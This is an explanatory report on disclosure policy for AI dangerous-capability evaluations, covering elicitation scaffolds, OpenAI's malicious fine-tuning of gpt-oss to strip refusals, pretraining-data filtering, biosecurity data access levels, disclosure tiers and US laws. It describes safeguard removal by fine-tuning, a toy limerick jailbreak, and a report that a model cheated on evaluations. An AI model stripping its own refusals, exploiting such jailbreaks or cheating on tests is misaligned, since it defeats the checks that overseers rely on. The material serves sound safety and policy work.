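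The team, now called METR, has become much more open. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) explains how the team's two usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, work. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Triframe adds an adviser that considers strategy before each action. METR has also put the code for some of its agents online, and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol described specific ways the model cheated, the kind of discussion that was missing in 2023.

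METR gives away less by doing this than it would have in 2023. It compared its scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and neither product did better than METR's scaffolds when running Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Anyone who wants a capable agent can therefore buy one about as good. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers already possess most of what METR would be giving them. This wouldn't be true of a scaffold built specially for work with pathogens.

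METR still cannot publish everything it learns. It signed a non-disclosure agreement for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the evaluation, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reporting effort instead of method

As a compromise, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers publish how much effort they put into elicitation, such as the number of hours, or the general type of method, such as tool use, and keep the implementation private. The sourdough company might write: "Two engineers spent 60 hours on elicitation. The model had a calculator and a notes file, and we took a vote among five drafts." Readers would know the company had made a serious attempt, but competitors would still have to write the prompts and code themselves.

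The number of hours spent on elicitation is a poor guide to how well it succeeded. OpenAI nearly tripled a score by changing two settings, while another team could spend 500 hours refining a scaffold that discards the model's reasoning. An experienced engineer may also get further in a day than a beginner does in a month. The number is most useful when it is low. If a developer spent only three hours trying to get dangerous help from its model and failed, that is weak evidence that the model can't provide it.

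A developer could report other figures that would be more informative and reveal just as little, without publishing any of its code. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score over a range of token budgets and explaining how the test was set up, such as how many answers the model could submit and whether it learned which were correct. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, readers can see that the test didn't reach the model's limit.

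It could also run the test twice, once with a simple public scaffold and once with its own. Outsiders could repeat the first test and see how much the private scaffold adds, and a trusted evaluator could check the second. The ARC Prize Foundation similarly puts both of its scores on the leaderboard with clear labels. Its testing code is public, although OpenAI doesn't let anyone see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. But rivals and attackers can infer from a large gap between the two scores that a much better scaffold exists, which may be enough to start them looking for it.

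The compromise protects some methods better than others. A set of prompts that gets a model to plan work on a particular virus may take experts weeks to write, and nobody could reconstruct it from the words "expert-written prompts, 200 hours". But a competent engineer who hears the names "retained reasoning" and "compaction" already knows most of what to do.

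## Fine-tuning and training data for dangerous capabilities

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train the model further, as well as build a scaffold around it. When someone trains a model to be better at a dangerous task, the case for keeping their examples and settings secret is stronger than for anything else in this field. Few people have an honest use for a dataset that makes a model better at planning an attack, and most of them could ask for it privately, whereas thousands of honest developers lose something useful when a general training method is kept private. Publishing the dataset would also give amateurs the part they find hardest, because collecting good examples takes much more expertise than running a training script.

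Some evaluators have to build such datasets anyway, because they can't find out how dangerous a model could become without trying to make it dangerous.

### Why an evaluator would train a harmful model

Suppose the sourdough company is about to let anyone download its model. It has trained the model to refuse questions about a poisonous additive, and in tests the model refuses 99% of them. That figure applies only to the model as released. A customer could fine-tune the model to stop refusing, then train it on new material about the additive. The company can estimate how far such a customer would get only by doing the same fine-tuning and training itself before release.

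*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the safety evaluations reported for recent open-weight models, which measured how often the released model refused unsafe requests. The paper proposes "malicious fine-tuning", in which the evaluator plays the attacker, trains the model to be as capable as possible at something harmful, and then tests it. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers has less need for this, because it decides who may fine-tune the model.

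The public has a strong claim to know how an open-weight model scored after being fine-tuned for dangerous capabilities, because the developer can't take back the weights once they are released. Knowing the score gives an attacker little help in reaching it, whereas the fine-tuning procedure would save them much of the work. A worrying score is riskier to publish, because attackers can learn from it that fine-tuning works. But a developer that gets such a score before release can still withhold the weights, and then attackers have no copy of that model to fine-tune.

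### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They also studied whether the model would give new abilities to people who already had other open-weight models.

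They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to train one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and trained another on 264 hacking exercises. They didn't try to improve its ability to do AI research because they thought it was far below the High level there and unlikely to gain much from a little extra training.

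The main closed comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. The open-weight comparisons were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Some of the results below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

| Test | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge of biology | One point above o3 in the paper, below it in the model card |
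| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below o3 and below a strong expert (36.4%) |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated computer networks | No success without hints |

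Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in hacking. Part of the biology gain came from the model no longer refusing, and part came from the browser. In hacking, the original model had never refused, and the fine-tuned version improved so little that chance could explain it. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical on an attacker's own machines but would probably alert the owner of a live system.

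OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, and the paper says the results contributed to that decision.

How much of an advance gpt-oss seemed over other open-weight models depended partly on the timing of the study. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. During the study, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were strong enough that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a series of releases could gradually reach High capability even if each one adds little. A developer that compares its model only with those people can already download would miss this gradual increase.

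The study also gives a low estimate of the worst case, because Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple scaffolds and didn't try putting back the hazardous text that OpenAI had removed before pretraining. On the other hand, they didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those.

### What outsiders could check

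Wallace and colleagues considered whether their paper would help attackers and decided that publishing it would do more good than harm if they described the training only in general terms. They did not release the fine-tuned weights. As outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang saw more than the public did.

| Information | What the public received | What reviewers received |
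|---|---|---|
| Approach | The type of training and the assumed attacker | An early draft and a meeting with the researchers |
| Training data | Names of the public sources, brief descriptions of the internal ones | A detailed account of the data and tasks |
| Model responses | No full transcripts | Transcripts from an earlier trial on OpenAI's o4-mini |
| Fine-tuned model | Scores | SecureBio could test it |
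| Thresholds for High | A general definition | Nothing more specific, according to METR |

Wallace and colleagues' training material included public sources such as the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, the proxy test by Li and colleagues. An attacker could train a model on the same questions.

Outsiders have the released model's weights, so they can test it and fine-tune it with their own data to see whether it becomes more dangerous than OpenAI reported. Few closed-model results can be challenged this directly. But a group that made the model more dangerous would have the kind of recipe that OpenAI withheld, and would have to decide how to contradict OpenAI without publishing the recipe.

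They can't check how skilfully OpenAI fine-tuned its own version, or inspect the private test questions. The published accounts also differ in places. The paper describes 54% on the test of published protocols as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus score. The paper implies that hints helped some models to attack the simulated networks, but the card reports that hints didn't help any model. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the second disagreement but not the first.

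METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and didn't ask METR to judge whether it should release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations. Its table lists eight as implemented, although METR says OpenAI counted nine. Several of the recommendations improved the study. For example, an early version of the protocol test had overestimated the models' abilities, and OpenAI corrected the test and reran it on all the models.

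METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't tell METR what they were, why it chose them or how it registered them. The missing details matter because o3 had already beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all except the protocol test. That test has 108 questions, so a score of 42% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Readers can't tell whether a slightly higher score would have changed the verdict.

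Secrecy about thresholds is harder to justify than secrecy about training data. An attacker learns nothing useful from a rule such as "High means beating the median expert on all four tests". Publishing the rule would make it harder for a company to change the threshold after seeing its results, which may be inconvenient for the company but isn't a security risk. OpenAI also had METR remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because it considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

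### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

OpenAI could describe its approach in general terms partly because the idea was old. Researchers had shown years earlier that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and uncensored versions of open-weight models were already online. A 2022 experiment was harder to publish safely because anyone who understood the result would also know how to reproduce it.

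Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* how they used drug-discovery software to propose toxic molecules. Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose software proposes new drug molecules and normally avoids those it predicts will be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the team had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including the nerve agent VX, although the training data contained no nerve agents.

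The team didn't make any of the molecules, work out how to make them, or publish any of the new structures. These precautions kept the most dangerous data private, but the paper still revealed the idea, which was to reverse a preference already built into many drug-design programs. In Bostrom's terms, the paper avoided a data hazard but created an idea hazard. The team admitted that the possibility had never occurred to them before the invitation, so it had probably not occurred to many of their readers either.

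Some chemists thought the paper overstated the danger. The toxicity scores were a program's predictions, and making and handling a nerve agent is much harder than designing one. Derek Lowe, a drug chemist who writes a column for *Science*, pointed out that an attacker didn't need a new compound when sarin and VX already existed. If he is right, the paper gave attackers little, and it warned a field that had hardly discussed the subject. But it might have been enough to tell drug companies and governments that such software could be misused, without publishing how many molecules it generated or how long it took.

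### Saying what a model has not learned

Developers can speak more freely about data they left out. The Frontier Model Forum would keep private the specific data that makes a model better at a biology test, but it notes that developers may wish to announce that they excluded a subject such as virology. An attacker who reads the announcement learns that the model has a gap, but they could also discover this by asking it a few questions, and they would still need the missing data to fill the gap.

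The information is useful to everyone else because a model that fails a dangerous question may have learned the answer but refused to give it, or may never have learned it. The difference matters for open-weight models, since fine-tuning easily removes refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether fine-tuning can also restore missing knowledge. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model's training data was unfiltered. For the others, a program first looked for documents with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed all of those documents, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program to keep some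 harmless documents in the last stage. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, well above chance, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not measurably lower their scores on tests of general knowledge.

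They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within several hundred training steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps.

The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. Li and colleagues had spent more than $200,000 on WMDP's questions and accompanying documents, which covered only fairly harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, also notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. If this is right, filtering makes it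 more important to keep dangerous fine-tuning data private, because an attacker would lack that data.

The protection had limits. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage, much as a model with a web browser could. No safeguard they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with helpful passages. The models were also small and not very capable. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the original WMDP questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how well a leading model could make up for missing knowledge by reasoning.

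The gpt-oss study gives another reason for caution. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from that model's pretraining text and cut several other biology sources by about half. But after Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not cut those sources. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' results, because their strict filter removed every document it flagged, whereas OpenAI kept about half of the other biology sources. A model can learn most of what a collection of textbooks has in common from half of the books.

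The statement "we filtered out hazardous biology" is safe to publish, but readers may learn very little from it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had precisely described what or how much they removed, how they did it, or how they knew it had worked. Without helping an attacker much, a developer could publish the proportion of documents it removed, the model's scores with and without the filter, and whether fine-tuning brought the knowledge back.

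The filter needs more care because a program that finds hazardous documents to delete them could also help someone collect them. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution. They judged the remaining risk to be small because they had worked only with proxies and known attacks, and because people could already download stronger models.

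### Access levels for biological data

A developer that leaves virology out of a model's training data can't stop others from adding it later if the data is freely available. Evo 2 is a biology model that learns from genetic sequences the way a language model learns from text. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, so it predicted the properties of human viruses poorly. When other researchers fine-tuned it on some of the missing viruses, its predictions improved.

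Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, therefore propose controlling the data before it reaches developers. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What it covers, in outline | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, with logs and download limits |
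| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users who have proved their identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, they couldn't take away its raw weights. Medical researchers already use similar systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

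The rules would cover only new data, so data already online would stay there. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write the rules and want them to bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. In the United States this would probably need a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the country has no single federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, beyond a programme for certain listed agents and toxins.

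More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference in 2025, and Yassif describes growing agreement on managed access among experts in health security. But even advocates present such controls as an exception to open access. The companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), says that open access has generally served science well and that almost all fields should keep it.

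Even a narrow exception to open science raises practical concerns. Bloomfield and colleagues report that when the US National Institutes of Health restricted access to human genetic data, its committees could take months to answer a request. Scientists complained that some decisions were arbitrary or meant to block research the committees disliked. Appeals were difficult or impossible. The proposal would therefore guarantee a deadline for each decision and an appeal to a neutral body. However, it would also need many more reviewers who understand both virology and AI.

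It is also scientifically uncertain whether the levels are in the right order. They treat experimental measurements of what a virus does as more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but some models already predict from sequences how well viruses will thrive. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the scheme if models can learn enough from sequences. Much of level 1 would then belong at a higher level, and a rule meant for a small amount of data would affect ordinary virology.

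*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an admirer of Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal, points out that the proposal might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. The proposal would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would have helped once officials recognised the pandemic, but perhaps not in the first weeks, when scientists were still working out how serious it was. Once the data was public, nobody could restrict it again after the outbreak ended.

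## Disclosure tiers and legal duties

Bloomfield and colleagues' levels would restrict who can use dangerous biological data. Evaluators can similarly decide who gets to read each part of their findings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for reporting biology evaluations, drawing on discussions with experts and the views of its member companies. It called the scheme preliminary, and no company has to follow it.

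| Tier | Who receives it | Same tier whatever the result | Tier may depend on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific domain, general methods, profile of participants, limitations, full methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, headline findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers, go-betweens | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of results, model enhancements |
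| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

A threat model describes who might cause harm and by what steps. Many of the Forum's experts wanted to make model enhancements (scaffolds and fine-tuning) public.

Under this precautionary scheme, evaluators share something more widely only when they are highly confident that it won't create an information or attention hazard. Anyone who wants to publish a detail therefore has to show that it is safe, even if nobody has shown that withholding it does any good.

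The Forum would keep a specific vulnerability private until the developer fixes it, or for a set period such as 12 months. In the meantime, evaluators could tell a trusted network that a weakness exists without naming the model or explaining how to exploit it.

### How the result changes the tier

Evaluators can move eight of the 18 kinds of information in the scheme to another tier once they know the result. For example, they would normally name the model they tested, but not if the name would lead attackers to a model that gives harmful answers and has poor safeguards. They would normally publish a headline finding, but a finding that confirms a new biological threat may be too sensitive.

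The Forum's guidance is inconsistent about whether to name a publicly available model with a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. In one passage the Forum would name a vulnerable model if it is publicly available, because outside security experts could then help with the problem, but in another it would not name a model with this kind of vulnerability.

The Forum accepts that when a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful evidence private and publish only high-level information, such as the overall level of risk. But some of its experts wanted a higher standard of openness for every category of information when researchers claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

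They reason that publishing details about a model without the ability gives away little, and that outsiders need those details to check a claim the developer may rely on when it releases the model. A developer that wrongly decides its model is dangerous also faces delays and unnecessary safeguards, so it has a strong reason to look again. If it wrongly decides the model is safe, much of the harm falls on other people.

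A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is a good reason to publish its failed attempts, with hazardous details removed, and an account of how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the capability. It is a much weaker reason to publish the test, because the failed answers may be harmless but the questions and answer key are equally dangerous whether the model passes or fails.

A developer can also make neither claim, as Google did when it said only what it could not rule out about Gemini 4 Argon. It is unclear how much evidence the Forum would want a developer to publish with such a statement.

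### What the public learns about dangerous models

Under these rules, people outside the trusted networks get less detail about models that can do more harm. They still learn the overall level of risk, which is the most important fact. In practice, companies have published much more than that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 reports contained more evidence than their earlier ones, although the models were more dangerous.

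If companies published only the risk level, readers couldn't check it or decide how to respond to the risk. A legislator who knows only that a model poses a "high" biological risk can't tell whether the best response is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, restrict access to the model or train more laboratory inspectors.

Withholding details can also give the secret away. If developers withhold them mainly after alarming results, readers will learn to treat a gap as an alarm. Let *d* be the share of evaluations that find a serious danger, *w* the chance that a developer withholds the details after such a finding, and *h* the chance that it withholds them after a harmless one. When details are missing, the probability of a serious danger is

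*dw* / (*dw* + (1 − *d*)*h*).

Suppose that 10% of evaluations find a danger, and that developers withhold the details of 90% of those evaluations and 20% of the others. A reader who notices that details are missing should raise the probability of danger from 10% to 33%. If developers never withheld harmless results, the probability would rise to 100%. If they withheld dangerous and harmless results equally often, it would stay at 10%, but the public would lose a lot of harmless information.

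Withholding a result can reveal something about it. This hardly matters for the overall verdict, which the Forum would usually publish anyway, but it matters more for detailed scores. If a company normally publishes scores for six topics and then publishes only five, attackers can tell which topic to try. The company can avoid this by deciding before the test which scores it will publish, whatever they turn out to be.

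### Sorting ten facts

Suppose the sourdough company worries that somebody will use its model to spoil a rival's starter, the live culture that makes dough rise, before a village baking competition. It tests whether the model helps beginners to plan this, and ends up with ten facts to sort:

| | Fact | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test asked whether the model helps beginners to spoil a starter | Public | It states the question without giving a method |
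| 2 | Of 80 amateur bakers, half used the model and half used baking books | Public | Readers need the design to judge the comparison |
| 3 | Judges thought 24 of the 40 plans made with the model would work, against 12 of the 40 made with books | Public | It shows the size of the risk and contains no instructions |
| 4 | With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 to 51 percentage points | Public | It stops readers from trusting the result too much |
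| 5 | A full account of how a saboteur would enter the kitchen, choose an ingredient and avoid suspicion | Trusted networks | It helps experts check the test, but it is also a plan |
| 6 | The prompts and search tool that drew out the best answers | Trusted networks | Other evaluators need them, but so would a saboteur |
| 7 | The model chooses ingredients well but is bad at judging when to add them | Trusted networks (hard case) | It tells a saboteur which advice to follow |
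| 8 | The model stops refusing if the request is a limerick | Private until fixed | Anyone could use it at once |
| 9 | Last year's model, which anyone can download, has the same weakness | Private (hard case) | The company can't repair copies that people already have |
| 10 | The 600 records of ruined starters used to fine-tune the model for the test | Private | They could give another model the same skill |

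Fact 7 is hard to assign to a tier because the competition's organisers could use it but are not in the company's network. If they knew that the model's advice on ingredients was good, they would inspect the starters for anything unusual. The company could recommend the inspection without explaining what the model does well. That would give the organisers most of the benefit, though they may not take the recommendation seriously without the evidence.

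Fact 9 is harder to handle than fact 8. The company can repair the new model and then publish fact 8, but it will never be able to repair every copy of the old one. If it publishes fact 9 after 12 months, the limerick will still work just as well on the unrepaired copies. Naming the old model would let honest users switch to a safer one, but saboteurs would also learn which version to keep. The company could first ask the websites that host the model to remove it. After that, secrecy would protect the village only until somebody else thought to try a limerick.

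Some facts belong in more than one tier. For fact 6, the company could tell the public how many hours it spent on elicitation and give the prompts only to other evaluators.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need to use the model as well as read about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

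| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions, reading the model's written reasoning, testing it without refusals or filters | Topics left out of training, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, and seeing the probabilities of the model's output tokens | Detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large increases in ability |
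| AL3 | Seeing and changing the model's internal calculations | Full internal reports and transcripts, contents of datasets, design of scaffolds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The paper matches these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access. The meaning of "appropriate" is open to disagreement, but the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about one week.

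Deeper access makes a model's hidden abilities easier to detect, but it also exposes more of the company's secrets. For example, an evaluator can work out the size of parts of the network from token probabilities. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry methods from one to another, so there is a risk of accelerating AI development even when nobody publishes anything. The paper recommends safeguards that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened and reading rooms at the company's offices. It describes AL2 as clearly achievable for leading companies today.

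At the paper's AL3, an evaluator would see a detailed breakdown of the training datasets, but the Forum would withhold data that improves a model's score on a biology test, even from trusted networks. Withholding it keeps dangerous data secure but makes it harder for an evaluator to tell whether the developer trained the model for the test.

None of these levels determines what an evaluator may tell the public. A company can open all its records to an evaluator who has signed an agreement not to discuss them.

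### Sharing a model of the risk

An evaluation shows what an AI model can do, but governments also want to know how likely someone is to use it to cause harm. A risk model estimates this by breaking the path to harm into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build risk models and who should see them.

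Suppose a saboteur has a 50% chance of getting into the kitchen, a 40% chance of choosing an ingredient that works and a 60% chance of avoiding suspicion. If these steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12%. If an AI model raises the chance of choosing an ingredient that works to 80%, the chance of success doubles to 24%.

A risk model's structure consists of its steps and the connections between them, and its parameters are the probabilities. Participants suggested that the structure is often more useful to share than the parameters, which may be more sensitive and are less likely to apply in another setting. Participants would publish general insights and share detailed scenarios, parameters and some parts of the structure only with trusted technical bodies.

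But the parameters are also what outsiders most need to check. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are poor, small changes in assumptions can greatly change a risk model's conclusion. In the example, if the saboteur's chance of avoiding suspicion were 20% instead of 60%, the overall risk would fall by two-thirds. A developer could publish the range of results from plausible assumptions and state which assumption matters most, without giving every number. Publishing the structure is not always safe either, because with a new kind of attack the sequence of steps may be the dangerous information.

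Participants also worried that developers and evaluators who reveal a danger before there is a remedy might be sued or have their reputations damaged. The participants suggested a "safe harbor", a rule that protects people who disclose risks in good faith. Without one, a company's lawyers may advise it not to tell anyone, even people who could help.

### Who joins a trusted network

The Forum lists the kinds of people who might belong to a trusted network but sets no criteria for admission. In practice, whoever holds the information decides who else may see it. For example, SecureBio chooses who gets its virology questions, and developers choose which evaluators see their transcripts.

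The Forum's list includes other AI developers. Sharing scaffolding methods with them instead of publishing the methods may reduce misuse, but it does little to prevent acceleration, because these companies are the most able to use them. The people most likely to be left out are independent researchers without industry contacts, small developers of open-weight models, and officials in countries with no large AI company. If a company decides whom to trust, it may also exclude its critics.

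At the workshop, some participants suggested giving people different amounts of detail according to their security clearance or legal responsibilities. This would take the decision about who sees what away from developers, but it would exclude most academics and many foreign experts. Participants also wanted an independent body, outside both government and industry, to hold and share reports. Their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA set up because companies hesitated to give safety information directly to regulators. They added that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it has previously sold services to.

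Admitting more people makes leaks more likely. Conjecture calculates that a network of 100 people who are each 99% reliable has a 37% chance of keeping all its secrets. But a small network can miss mistakes that an outsider would notice. Published admission criteria and a right of appeal, like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biological data, would make it harder to exclude someone for being inconvenient, though they would not remove this trade-off.

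### What the law requires

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the changes in that version brought it closer to California's law. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

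| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | The company's safety framework; a report with each new model; from large developers, summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Sent only to authorities | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
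| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law. The New York details come from the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced in January. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) shows that the final law has the same ten sections.

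#### Which models are covered

Both states' laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most risk assessment duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

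Some capable models fall below these thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold but below the American one, and that Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch's index, is below both. Developers often keep the amount of computation secret, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law covers a model. California requires its Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions, which it must do by 1 January 2027.

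#### What counts as publishing a result

The state laws require summaries of risk assessments and their results, but not sample questions, elicitation methods or human baselines. California encourages but does not require developers to follow industry best practices. A company could probably comply with a short summary that would score badly under the STREAM standard. It can also publish the summary on the day it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object first.

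The ban on misleading statements may be more demanding. Both states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it claimed that its model couldn't help with an attack but left out a test showing that it could with a better scaffold.

California and New York also require large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any. Neither law has an equivalent of the Forum's middle tier. Both direct information to the public or the government and leave any sharing among trusted experts to private agreement.

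#### What companies may redact

A redaction must be necessary to protect one of the interests in the table. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in its current form on Public.Law, also requires the developer to describe the character of the redaction and its justification, and to keep the original text for five years. New York's bill has the same redaction clause.

California now requires companies that redact their safety frameworks to give a reason for the redaction. This should help readers tell whether information was withheld for commercial or safety reasons, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's report on GPT-4. However, the reason can be vague if a fuller explanation would reveal the secret, and "trade secrets" is a broad category that could cover prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning data, whether or not they are dangerous.

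California's redaction clause doesn't require a developer to send the unredacted text to anyone. Under the EU Code, the European Commission's AI Office receives the full report, and the public may get only a summary. Europeans can read less than Californians can, so they depend more on the regulator to notice a bad evaluation.

#### Models that companies use internally

The state laws require the least public disclosure about models that companies use internally but have not released. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish risk assessments for these models. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed that duty and made summaries of the assessments confidential. Companies now send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

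This situation worries Kokotajlo, who expects companies to use their most powerful systems privately for months. Officials will see a summary, which is better than nobody outside the company knowing. But from 2027 the Office's annual public report will cover only safety incidents, with company names removed, and not what the unreleased models can do.

New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can consider additional reporting and publication rules. The state allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during the same amendments. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so public embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

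### Secret criteria in the federal framework

The US government has also begun to test models before release, under rules that the public can't read. President Trump ordered this in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The non-profit Protect Democracy describes the order in its *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against four federal agencies. Officials were to create a classified set of benchmarks and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order doesn't define. They were also to agree on a voluntary framework with developers, who would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such a model. Selected "trusted partners" could then use it before everyone else.

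On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official confirmed that it was unclassified, but said that didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone, and declined to describe it. Protect Democracy alleges that the government has shared the terms with a select group of AI companies.

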